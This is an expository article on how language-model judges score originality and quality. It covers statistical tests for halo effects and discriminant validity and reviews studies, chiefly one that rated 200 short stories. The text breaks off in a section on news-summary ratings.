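# Language-model judges rating originality separately from response quality

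## What a model judge is asked when it rates originality and quality

A model judge is a language model that researchers or developers prompt to score or compare texts in place of a human rater, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", a name still in use. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

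Many judges return a single grade. Others return an originality score, for how new or unusual a response is, and a quality score, for how good it is overall or in some component such as coherence or effectiveness. The two scores may still measure the same thing. The originality score can depend on how smoothly a text reads, how long it is, or how closely it resembles the judge's own writing. Psychologists call a similar problem in human raters the halo effect, in which an impression on one dimension affects the scores on the others. It is unsettled how strongly this effect influences model judges. Their ratings agree poorly with people's on whole stories and better on short ideas.

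### The prompt, the rubric, the text and the score

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, rated short stories with a prompt that has the usual parts. It tells the model to act as an objective text evaluator, then gives the name and definition of one criterion, a scale from 1 to 5, and the story. The judge (Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta) has to return a whole-number score, a justification of at most 30 words and a short excerpt as evidence, in a fixed, machine-readable format. A score of 5 means clear, strong evidence of the criterion, 3 means mixed evidence, and 1 means none. These anchors are the same for all eleven criteria, so the judge has to infer the difference between a 2 and a 4 in originality from a two-sentence definition.

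A rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale, can be more explicit than that. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) includes a template that describes each score from 1 to 5 separately and requires the judge to write feedback before giving a number.

A model judge can score one text at a time (*pointwise* judging), or it can compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie (*pairwise* judging). Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts (100 ideas make 4,950 pairs). They also note that pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to drift when a newer model replaces the judge. Pairwise verdicts also depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two near-identical answers and then reversed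 them, it kept its verdict only 65% of the time. The common remedy is to ask twice, in both orders, and count a win only if the verdicts match.

Researchers who want several scores per text can request them all in one call (*joint prompting*) or each in a separate call with a fresh context (*isolated prompting*). With isolated prompting, the judge rates originality without access to the fluency score it has just given. Tutone and colleagues switched from joint to isolated prompting after finding in preliminary tests that scores on the different criteria moved together too closely. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the criteria in a joint prompt also affects the scores. They moved each criterion through every position in the list, for six judges and two sets of human-rated texts. Position changed the score significantly in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest shift in a criterion's average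 was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

### Creativity inside a single verdict

Many widely used judge prompts mention creativity without asking for a score on it. The default prompts of Zheng and colleagues list six factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) but ask for only one overall rating or one winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces the judge prompt of Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark for chat models. The judge first writes its own answer, then weighs helpfulness, and considers "creativity and novelty" when needed, before giving a single verdict.

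Nobody can read off such a verdict how much the creativity counted. It is possible to estimate it, though. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, once for an overall winner and then separately on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They modelled each judge's overall choice as a weighted sum of its own attribute comparisons:

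Pr(A wins) ≈ σ(b + w·d)

Here d records which response has more of each attribute, w holds the weight of each attribute, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights differed considerably between judges, but each judge's weights stayed nearly the same when Cao and colleagues refitted them on another part of the data. The judges differed much less in their attribute comparisons. Pairs of judges that picked opposite winners still agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons, excluding two judges with severe position bias.

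One case compares two home-workout plans. All 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 judges with a consistent view on insight found plan A more insightful. Their overall verdicts split 8 to 11. Insight is not originality, but the case shows that judges asked about one attribute at a time can pick different winners for different attributes, which an overall verdict would hide.

An overall quality score is a poor comparison for an originality score. If the quality prompt lists creativity as a factor, the two scores overlap by design, so some agreement between them is not the judge's error. A narrower quality score, for coherence or command of language, makes a cleaner comparison.

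### Originality and quality as things to rate

The standard view in creativity research is that a creative product must be both novel and useful. *Redefining assessment tasks to promote students’ creativity and integrity* groups the terms originality, infrequency and unusualness with novelty, and value, effectiveness and appropriateness with usefulness. According to *A new method for training creativity*, some scholars hold instead that creativity consists entirely or almost entirely of novelty.

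Judge rubrics turn these ideas into questions about a text. Tutone and colleagues define originality as the statistical rarity of an approach, and ask whether the text avoids clichés compared with other texts on the same topic. They ask separately about novelty, meaning whether the core idea is fresh. Their quality criteria include effectiveness (does the story entertain and satisfy the prompt?) and value (is it worth reading?). Elaboration, the amount of detail in a response, is separate from both originality and quality. A story can describe a stock plot in vivid detail or state a strange idea in one bare line. Researchers often approximate elaboration by length, so a judge can easily mistake it for something else.

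Studies of model judges take their human benchmarks from two older traditions. One is expert consensus rating, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982 as the consensual assessment technique. According to the Encyclopedia of Creativity, it relies on independent, subjective judgments by people who know the field in which the work was made. The researcher gives them no definition of creativity. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, call this a theoretically neutral stance on criteria and a way around the argument over definitions. The ratings are trustworthy because the raters agree without having conferred. Raters can also judge how technically well done or how pleasing a product is separately from how creative it is, so the method can accommodate the distinction between originality and quality. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge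 and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, used a typical modern version, in which three trained raters independently scored 1,103 ideas for creativity from 1 to 7 and the average became the human score.

The other tradition comes from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which Ellis Paul Torrance developed in the 1960s. Test-takers might list unusual uses for a cardboard box, or turn an unfinished figure into a drawing. Scorers look at four main dimensions:

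- Fluency is the number of relevant responses.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories among them.
- Originality is how rare the responses are among test-takers.
- Elaboration is how much detail they contain.

*What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* explains that the scoring guide lists common responses, and an answer earns an originality point if it is not on the list. A student who turns one particular squiggle into a flower gets zero because many others do the same. The publishers renew the norms every ten years and fit them to different cultures, since what is common changes. A model judge that has to rate "statistical rarity" usually gets no such list, so it must rate the one text it is given using whatever sense of what is common it gained in training.

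Later researchers have applied Torrance's dimensions to stories. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of 48 stories that breaks creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions, under headings such as originality and flexibility. Three experts answered each question.

In Torrance's tests, *fluency* is the number of ideas a person produces, so someone who names thirty dull uses for a box scores high, but in most judge rubrics it means smooth language. Xu and colleagues, for instance, use a set of news summaries rated for fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, where counting ideas would make no sense. Tutone and colleagues combine the two senses in one definition, "linguistic smoothness and ease of idea generation", although a text can easily have one without the other. A correlation between fluency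 and originality therefore means something quite different in a study of box uses than in a study of stories.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Describe a lighthouse keeper's last night at work in two sentences." Here are four invented answers, based on two ideas, each written at two levels of polish.

- Polished and derivative: "As the sun sank beneath the waves, the old keeper climbed the winding stairs one final time, each step heavy with memory. He lit the lamp, gazed out over the restless sea, and knew that a part of him would always remain."
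- Polished and original: "On her last night she caught the moths in jam jars and carried them, a dozen at a time, down to the porch light of the bungalow she was moving to. She did not want them to come back tomorrow and find the tower dark."
- Rough and derivative: "the old keeper go up the stairs for the last time and he was sad. he lit the lamp and look at the sea and remember all the years he was their."
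- Rough and original: "last nite she put the moths in jars and took them down to the porch lite at her new house, it was lots of trips. so they dont come tomorow and its off."

Let the quality score cover the writing alone, and let both scores run from 1 to 5. A judge that separates the dimensions, and one that does not, might give these scores:

| Answer | Separating judge: originality | Separating judge: quality | Merging judge: originality | Merging judge: quality |
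|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, derivative | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Polished, original | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rough, derivative | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rough, original | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The merging judge rates the moths one point more original than the stairs at either level of finish. But it also adds two points of originality for polish, so the polished but clichéd stairs answer (4) scores higher than the rough but inventive moths answer (3). A test that used only well-written answers would never catch this error, because the merging judge ranks those answers correctly.

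### What a correlation tells

A correlation measures how closely two lists of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall together perfectly, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one rises as the other falls. In the table, the originality and quality scores correlate at 0 for the separating judge and at about 0.89 for the merging judge.

Lyu and colleagues averaged the creativity ratings of six models and found a correlation of 0.50 with their human scores, which they call moderate. Ideas that people rated higher tended to get higher ratings from the models too, with many exceptions. Squaring 0.50 gives 0.25, so a straight-line prediction from one set of scores would account for a quarter of the variation in the other. This is a Pearson correlation, the usual kind, written *r*. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ use only the order of the scores, and τ is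 usually smaller than ρ on the same data, so the values are not interchangeable. None of these measures shows how generous a judge's scores are. Adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, and if a judge gives every text a 5, the correlation can't be computed.

Ideally, a judge's originality scores correlate highly with people's originality scores. But a very high correlation between one judge's originality and quality scores is a warning that the judge may not be separating the two. It isn't proof, because in an ordinary set of texts the inventive writers may also be the skilled ones, and it takes further statistical tests to tell these explanations apart. The lighthouse answers show a correlation of 0 only because their design forces it. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* cites earlier work that found a modest but consistent inverse relationship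 between originality and usefulness when people rate them.

### How scores become training data

Judge scores also shape later models. In training on AI feedback, a developer samples several answers to a prompt and has a judge score them or pick the better of two. The developer can use those preferences to train a *reward model*, which outputs a score for any new answer, and then train the writing model to produce answers that score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and use the rubric scores directly. Suppose the reward is the sum of the two scores in the table. Under the separating judge, switching from the stairs to the moths adds 3 points, and so does cleaning up the prose. Under the merging judge, cleaning up the prose adds 5 points and the better idea adds 1. A model trained on the merging judge's scores gains little from finding a more original idea, since a fluent version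 of the expected answer already gets 9 of the 10 points. If the judge also favours text that resembles its own, training rewards typical writing even more. Tutone and colleagues warn of a closed loop in which models prepare the training data, grade the results and tune their successors without people checking, and writing becomes more uniform with each round.

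## How to tell whether two scores measure two things

Psychologists use the term *discriminant validity* for evidence that two scores meant to measure different things do differ. An invented example can carry most of the tests for it. A panel of people and a model judge score the same 200 stories for originality and for quality, and their scores correlate like this:

| | People: originality | People: quality | Judge: originality | Judge: quality |
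|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: originality | (0.55) | | | |
| People: quality | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge: originality | 0.40 | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| Judge: quality | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.80 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a set of scores agrees with a repeat of itself.

This is a *multitrait-multimethod table*, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. The traits are originality and quality, and the methods are people and the judge. Different prompts can also serve as methods. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes comparing a model's results on a direct question, a paraphrase and a version in another language.

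A judge that measures originality should agree with people about originality, and its originality scores should correlate more strongly with human originality scores than with human quality scores. This judge fails the second test, because its originality scores correlate at 0.40 with human originality and 0.50 with human quality. Its quality scores follow human originality slightly better (0.42) than its originality scores do. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the agreement between methods on the same trait (0.40 here) to exceed the correlation between different traits within one method (0.80 for the judge). That test is hard to pass, and the human ratings in this example also fail it, with a correlation of 0.60 between originality and quality.

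*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a table of correlations to compare two personality questionnaires, and requires low correlations between traits that theory treats as unrelated. Originality and quality may well be related, so a low correlation is the wrong target for them. It is better to compare the correlation between the model's originality and quality scores with the correlation between people's scores on the same texts.

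### The human baseline

The judge's originality and quality scores correlate at 0.80, and the human raters' at 0.60. Skilled writers may also have better ideas, so only the 0.20 difference counts against the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, shows that a judge's correlation can mislead without a human one for comparison. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, and each judge's scores on different competencies correlated at between 0.48 and 0.79. The human scores correlated at 0.64, so the judges' high correlations are not by themselves evidence of a strong halo effect.

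*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for GPT-3.5's ratings of news summaries. Most of the correlations between the model's scores on different criteria were well above those between human experts' scores. This is better evidence that the model confuses the criteria than a high correlation with no human baseline would be.

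The human baseline depends on who does the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on the same four criteria. The average correlation between criteria was 0.54 in the crowdworkers' ratings and 0.44 in the experts'. A judge with an average correlation of 0.50 would look worse than the experts at separating the criteria but better than the crowdworkers. The experts also followed a different procedure, rating in two rounds and able to see each other's first scores during the second. People have halo effects too, so even a careful baseline shows how a particular panel rates, not how strongly the criteria are related in the texts themselves.

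### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in two scores makes them look more distinct than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

For the judge, this gives 0.80 / √(0.85 × 0.80) = 0.97, so apart from noise, its originality and quality scores measure almost the same thing. The people's scores need the same correction because their originality ratings are noisy, which gives 0.60 / √(0.55 × 0.90) = 0.85. The gap between the judge's correlation and the people's shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12.

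The correction formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When one prompt asks for both scores, a passing impression can raise both. The corrected correlation is then too high, sometimes above 1.

Averaging several raters reduces the noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability R₁, the average of *k* similar raters has

R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

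Narayanan estimated a reliability of 0.559 for one expert's ratings of the summaries' coherence, which gives 0.79 for the average of three experts. Even an error-free judge would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than 0.89, the square root of 0.79.

Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. The crowd's average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.83, slightly above the experts'. Yet ratings from one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, correlated at 0.57 with the experts' and 0.03 with the crowd's. The two panels correlated with each other at only 0.04. Narayanan points out that correcting for noise would not reveal a problem with either panel.

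The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability estimate goes into the formula. Two scores that correlate at 0.40 have a corrected correlation of 0.77 if both have a reliability of 0.52, but 0.42 if both have a reliability of 0.95. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how easily someone could pick the wrong estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu computed KR-20, a common statistic that estimates reliability from how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no scoring error. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 reflects the answers and the checklist as well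 as the judge, and data from one judge under one prompt can't separate their effects.

Asking the judge to rate the same responses again can overestimate its reliability. Part of the variation between repeated calls comes from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In Sunkavalli's study, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of that variation, depending on the judge. At temperature 0, one judge returned exactly the same scores every time. Its reliability by this measure is 1, so correcting for unreliability has no effect. Zhu recommends varying the wording of the rating prompt to find out how much scores depend on it.

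### Holding human quality fixed

The judge's originality scores correlate at 0.40 with human originality. Some of that agreement may be indirect: the judge may reward quality, and people may find the better stories more original. A partial correlation estimates what is left among stories of equal human quality. With J for the judge's originality score, O for human originality and Q for human quality, it is

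r(J,O | Q) = (r_JO − r_JQ · r_OQ) / √((1 − r_JQ²)(1 − r_OQ²))

The table gives (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.10 / 0.69 = 0.14, so most of the apparent agreement about originality disappears once quality is held constant. Swapping O and Q gives 0.35, the agreement between the judge's originality score and human quality ratings among stories that people find equally original. The judge's originality score therefore seems to measure mostly quality.

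That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because people rated quality much more reliably than originality (0.90 against 0.55). A noisy measure shows a weaker partial correlation than a precise one even if the judge responds to both. Correcting all three correlations for the human raters' noise before computing the partial correlations raises the one for originality from 0.14 to 0.20 and lowers the one for quality from 0.35 to 0.15, which reverses their order. A partial correlation based on a few human originality ratings per story can therefore make a judge seem worse at separating originality from quality than it is, so the human reliabilities should be reported with it.

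*Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses the same tool to test whether models judge better on problems they can solve themselves. Most of the correlations fell below 0.3 after controlling for whether the judged answer was correct.

### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Another test, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio or HTMT, needs several measurements of each trait. Suppose 50 writers each answer ten prompts, and the judge scores every answer for originality and quality. Originality on one prompt should correlate, across writers, with originality on the other prompts. If originality and quality are distinct, it should correlate less with quality. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, define the ratio for judge scores as

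HTMT = r̄_OQ / √(r̄_OO · r̄_QQ)

Here r̄_OQ is the average correlation, ignoring signs, between originality and quality items, and r̄_OO and r̄_QQ are the averages within each trait. If the three averages are 0.38, 0.40 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.38 / √(0.40 × 0.45) = 0.90. A value near 1 means originality scores predict quality scores about as well as they predict other originality scores.

Feuer and colleagues use 0.85 as the limit, citing a 2015 paper that Jörg Henseler and colleagues wrote for marketing research. Feuer and colleagues report *factor collapse* in the judges they tested, with correlations above 0.93 between most criteria.

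A fixed limit on HTMT doesn't account for the human baseline. HTMT corrects for noise in much the same way as the formula for unreliability, and the correlation between people's two scores in the invented table was 0.85 after that correction. Their HTMT would be right at the limit, although nobody has shown that they confuse originality with quality. A low ratio doesn't prove that a judge measures originality either, because a judge that scored originality by counting rare words could still give originality scores quite distinct from its quality scores.

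### Residual halo

These tests compare whole sets of scores. *Residual halo* looks at where a judge departs from the score that a statistical model expects. Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from how good the essay is overall, how severe the judge is and how hard the criterion is. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Subtract the expected score from the actual one and divide by the standard deviation that the model predicts. This gives a standardised residual, z.
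2. Correlate a judge's residuals on one criterion with its residuals on another, across essays.
3. Average these correlations over all pairs of criteria.

If a judge that scores an essay higher than expected for grammar usually also scores it higher than expected for argument, the residuals (actual scores minus expected scores) correlate. This suggests that a general preference for the essay raised both scores. Essay quality alone doesn't produce this correlation, because the expected scores already account for quality.

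But the expected scores depend on which raters the model includes, and that choice can change the results a great deal. The same trained human raters had residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to people alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the judges were included. The comparison between judges and people also changed direction. Judges seemed at least as prone to halo as people when the two groups had scored different essays on different rubrics, but when both had scored the same essays on the same traits, no judge exceeded the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question still open.

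Residual halo can also miss errors that all the judges share. If every judge in the statistical model gives polished stories extra credit for originality, the model attributes part of that credit to the stories' real merit, so little of the error may show up in the residuals.

### Averages and ceilings

Correlations can be computed across responses or across the models that wrote them, and the answers can be far apart. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives both formulas:

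- Across responses: r = (1/n) Σ C(X_i, Y_i)
- Across models: r = C(X̄, Ȳ)

C is any correlation. X_i and Y_i are two sets of scores for the models' answers to prompt *i*, and X̄ and Ȳ are each model's average scores over all *n* prompts.

Averaging scores removes most of the noise and disagreement about single texts. *FindLink* (2026), which tests how well models assess links between scientific findings, reports a correlation of 0.958 between judge and human averages across 12 systems. It also warns that judge and human scores aren't interchangeable for single answers. Even the averages differed widely for one system, which got 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the judge.

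Correlating models' average scores for originality and quality can give a false impression of a halo effect. Suppose one model averages 4 on both scores and another averages 2 on both. The correlation between the averages is exactly 1, even if originality and quality are unrelated among each model's stories. A real comparison of 12 models has more data points but the same weakness, because the stronger models may write stories that are both more original and of higher quality.

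A correlation computed over all responses can overstate how well a judge compares answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined 5,000 chat prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Someone using a judge to pick the most original of four answers therefore needs the same-prompt correlation.

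Two scores can't be correlated if every response gets the top mark on both. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave all 100 model-written stories a 5 for originality, fluency, effectiveness and value. Some software or authors will report the correlation in such cases as 0, which a reader could mistake for excellent separation. *Do Before You Judge* reports a partial correlation of 0 for a model that had answered every question correctly, and attributes this to the perfect score, not to a missing relationship. Adding human-written stories with lower scores produces a correlation, but it may show only that the judge prefers one group of stories on every criterion.

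Finer scores can help when the judge's probability is split between two numbers. Narayanan averaged the digits from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of having the judge write a number. A text for which 4 and 5 are equally likely therefore scores 4.5. If the judge puts all its probability on 5 every time, only harder or more varied texts will bring out differences.

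### Changing only the idea or only the wording

All of these statistics describe unaltered texts, in which talent and originality are mixed. A researcher can separate them experimentally by changing only the idea or only the wording and seeing which score changes. In the four lighthouse answers, polish alone raised the merging judge's originality score but did not change the separating judge's.

Hu and colleagues built a test of this kind for criteria other than originality. They designed 18 edits, each meant to damage one quality of a text, such as swapping sentences to harm coherence or misspelling words to harm grammaticality. They applied the edits to 1,000 texts and averaged the drop in each score. The score for the damaged quality should fall, along with any broader criterion that includes it, and the other scores should stay the same. The models, including GPT-4, often changed those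 other scores too.

A judge can pass half of such a test by doing nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two rates:

- Invariance: S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] for edits T that should not change the verdict
- Sensitivity: R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for edits T that should change it

J(x) is the verdict on the original text and J(Tx) is the verdict on the edited one. A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that neither rate limits the other, so no amount of evidence that a judge ignores formatting would show whether it notices changes that matter.

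They tested whether seven judges in four domains could tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for instance by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the format, the register or the order of clauses. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them and a third did the judging. Three people, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, decided whether an edit made the claim go too far. Pairwise, they agreed 85% of the time.

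Chen and colleagues had each judge give a graded score. They then set the cut-off for counting a verdict as changed so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the changes that mattered, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9%. Judges noticed more often when a claim was made wider (0.383) than when it was made more certain (0.262).

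*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found something similar with health conversations. In 493 pairs, the response was changed from meeting a criterion to failing it, or the reverse. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 37.7% of the pairs.

Chen and colleagues did not test originality, so their sensitivity figure can't be assumed to apply to it. A judge that is poor at spotting overstated science could still be good at spotting a stock plot. A test of originality still needs both kinds of edit, though. An experiment that only rewords ideas measures invariance, and a judge that gives every idea a 4 for originality would pass it.

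The other half is harder to build for originality than for scientific claims. Deleting "may" changes one word, but replacing the stairs with the moths changes nearly the whole answer, and the new version may also be better written. People would have to confirm that the idea became more original and that the writing stayed equally good. Edits that add detail are even harder to build. Chen and colleagues planned two control edits that lengthened sentences without changing the claim, but had to drop both because the annotators disagreed too often. One of the three annotators thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. People could disagree in the same way about uses for a brick. "Use it as a bed warmer" and "heat it by the fire, wrap it in flannel and put it at the foot of the bed" might be one idea at two lengths, or the second might be more original.

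## Whether originality scores differ from quality scores when judges give both

The most direct evidence comes from Tutone and colleagues, who had people and a model judge rate the same 200 short stories on eleven criteria, including originality, fluency, effectiveness and value. The judge's scores differed across these criteria mainly for human-written stories. It gave every model-written story the top mark for originality and for most aspects of quality.

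### Two hundred stories and eleven criteria

Half of the stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises for others to turn into stories. For the other half, Tutone and colleagues drew another 100 premises from the forum and had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3) each write 20 stories of 200 to 500 words. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written each story.

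The human ratings came from 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities, who completed 441 evaluations. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated one criterion per call. Tutone and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, which took 6,600 calls. Asking for all the criteria in one call would have taken 600. In their preliminary tests, that approach had failed to pick out stories that were well written but derivative, or rough but creative. They give no correlations for those tests, so readers cannot tell how much the separate calls helped.

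These are the average scores from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | People: human stories | People: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
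| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

People gave the two groups of stories similar scores, and the averages differed significantly only for authenticity and elaboration, where the model stories scored higher. The judge scored the model stories higher on all eleven criteria, and gave every one of them a 5 for originality, creativity, fluency, effectiveness, value and elaboration. Because these scores don't vary, they can't be correlated or used to find the most original of the 100 model stories. The judge was a Llama model and none of the five models that wrote the stories was, so strictly speaking it wasn't rewarding its own text.

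The judge seems more discriminating on the human stories. It scored them higher for originality than for fluency, as one might expect of amateurs with good ideas. Novelty averaged about half a point less than originality, although the two are defined similarly. Usefulness had the lowest average and varied the most, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 for the other criteria.

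Some of these differences may come from guesswork more than from the judge's ability to tell the qualities apart. Usefulness is defined as whether the story is a valid response to its prompt, but the judge never saw the prompt and had to guess the premise.

### What the judge's scores followed

Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how the judge and people ranked the human-written stories. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at only 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity, and weak but statistically significant for originality. It did not differ significantly from zero for effectiveness, novelty, usefulness or surprise. Agreement on surprise was 0.01, so a surprise score of 5 from this judge does not indicate whether a reader would be surprised.

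The judge's creativity scores also seem to have measured something different from people's creativity ratings. People's ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, the qualities usually named in theories of creativity. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores, and not at all with surprise or usefulness. Its novelty scores were closer to its flexibility scores (variety of perspectives and themes) than to its originality scores.

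Creativity scores did not also correlate with surprise scores, as they would have under factor collapse, where a single impression determines all eleven scores. The scores were distinct enough to look like separate measurements, but they had little to do with what people meant by the same words. A researcher who checks only that originality and quality scores differ could therefore approve a judge whose originality score doesn't measure originality.

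However, the correlation between creativity and elaboration depends on the few human stories that scored below the maximum of 5. The 100 human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so they lost about 10 points in total, and they lost about 14 for elaboration. The model stories lost none on either criterion. A few human stories with little detail that lost points on both criteria could have produced the correlation. The correlation also does not show that more detail would have raised a story's creativity score.

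### Perplexity and originality

A judge rating originality has to rely on its own sense of what is common. Researchers can measure part of that sense with *perplexity*, which shows how unexpected a text is to a language model, word by word:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

The text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and P is the probability the model assigned to each token after reading the ones before it. A two-token text with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

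Tutone and colleagues found that the judge tended to give higher originality scores to stories with more predictable wording. Perplexity under the judge model correlated negatively with all eleven of its scores, moderately for originality and novelty and weakly for surprise and creativity. If the originality scores reflected how improbable a story was to the judge, they should have risen with perplexity.

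Several things other than a fault in the judge could explain part of this result. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is, but a story's originality may lie in its idea. The rough version of the lighthouse story is improbable partly because it spells "night" as "nite". People also gave slightly lower ratings to stories with high perplexity, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. In addition, models usually write predictable text, and this judge gave nearly all model stories top marks, so pooling them with the human stories would produce a negative correlation even if perplexity made no difference within either group. Among the model stories alone, perplexity had a very weak positive correlation with the judge's scores. The result still counts against treating a judge's originality score as a measure of how improbable a text is to the model.

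### One judge and about two readers per story

The 200 stories received 441 human evaluations, or about 2.2 per story. Suppose one reader's originality ratings have a reliability of 0.30, a hypothetical figure. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.49 for the average of 2.2 readers, and even an error-free judge would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.70. Noise in the human ratings may therefore explain some of the poor agreement on single stories. But it can't explain the judge's perfect scores for model stories, because an average over 100 stories is much more precise. People rated the originality of the model stories 3.18 on average, with a standard error of 0.09.

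The human comparison has another weakness. More than 90% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and Tutone and colleagues offered every story in both English and Italian. The five models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore rating a model's wording, which could have made the human and model stories seem more alike. The humans and models also wrote from different premises.

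The scale may have encouraged top marks. A 5 meant "excellent" for people, but for the judge it meant clear, strong and unambiguous evidence of the criterion, and a story can contain clear evidence of originality without being excellent on that criterion. The output format also required the judge to give its score before writing a justification.

Finally, Llama 3.3 70B may score unusually high. Of the twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian exam essays, it was the only one that scored above the human reference, by 30 points out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 189 points below the reference. Exam essays differ from short stories, but with differences this large between judges, another model might well have given the stories lower scores, leaving more room at the top of the scale.

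### A fluency score that ran against the experts

A similar mismatch appears in ratings of news summaries. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the 1,600 summaries of SummEval, a public benchmark with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers, in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Two open-weight judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in separate calls. Haldar and colleagues measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

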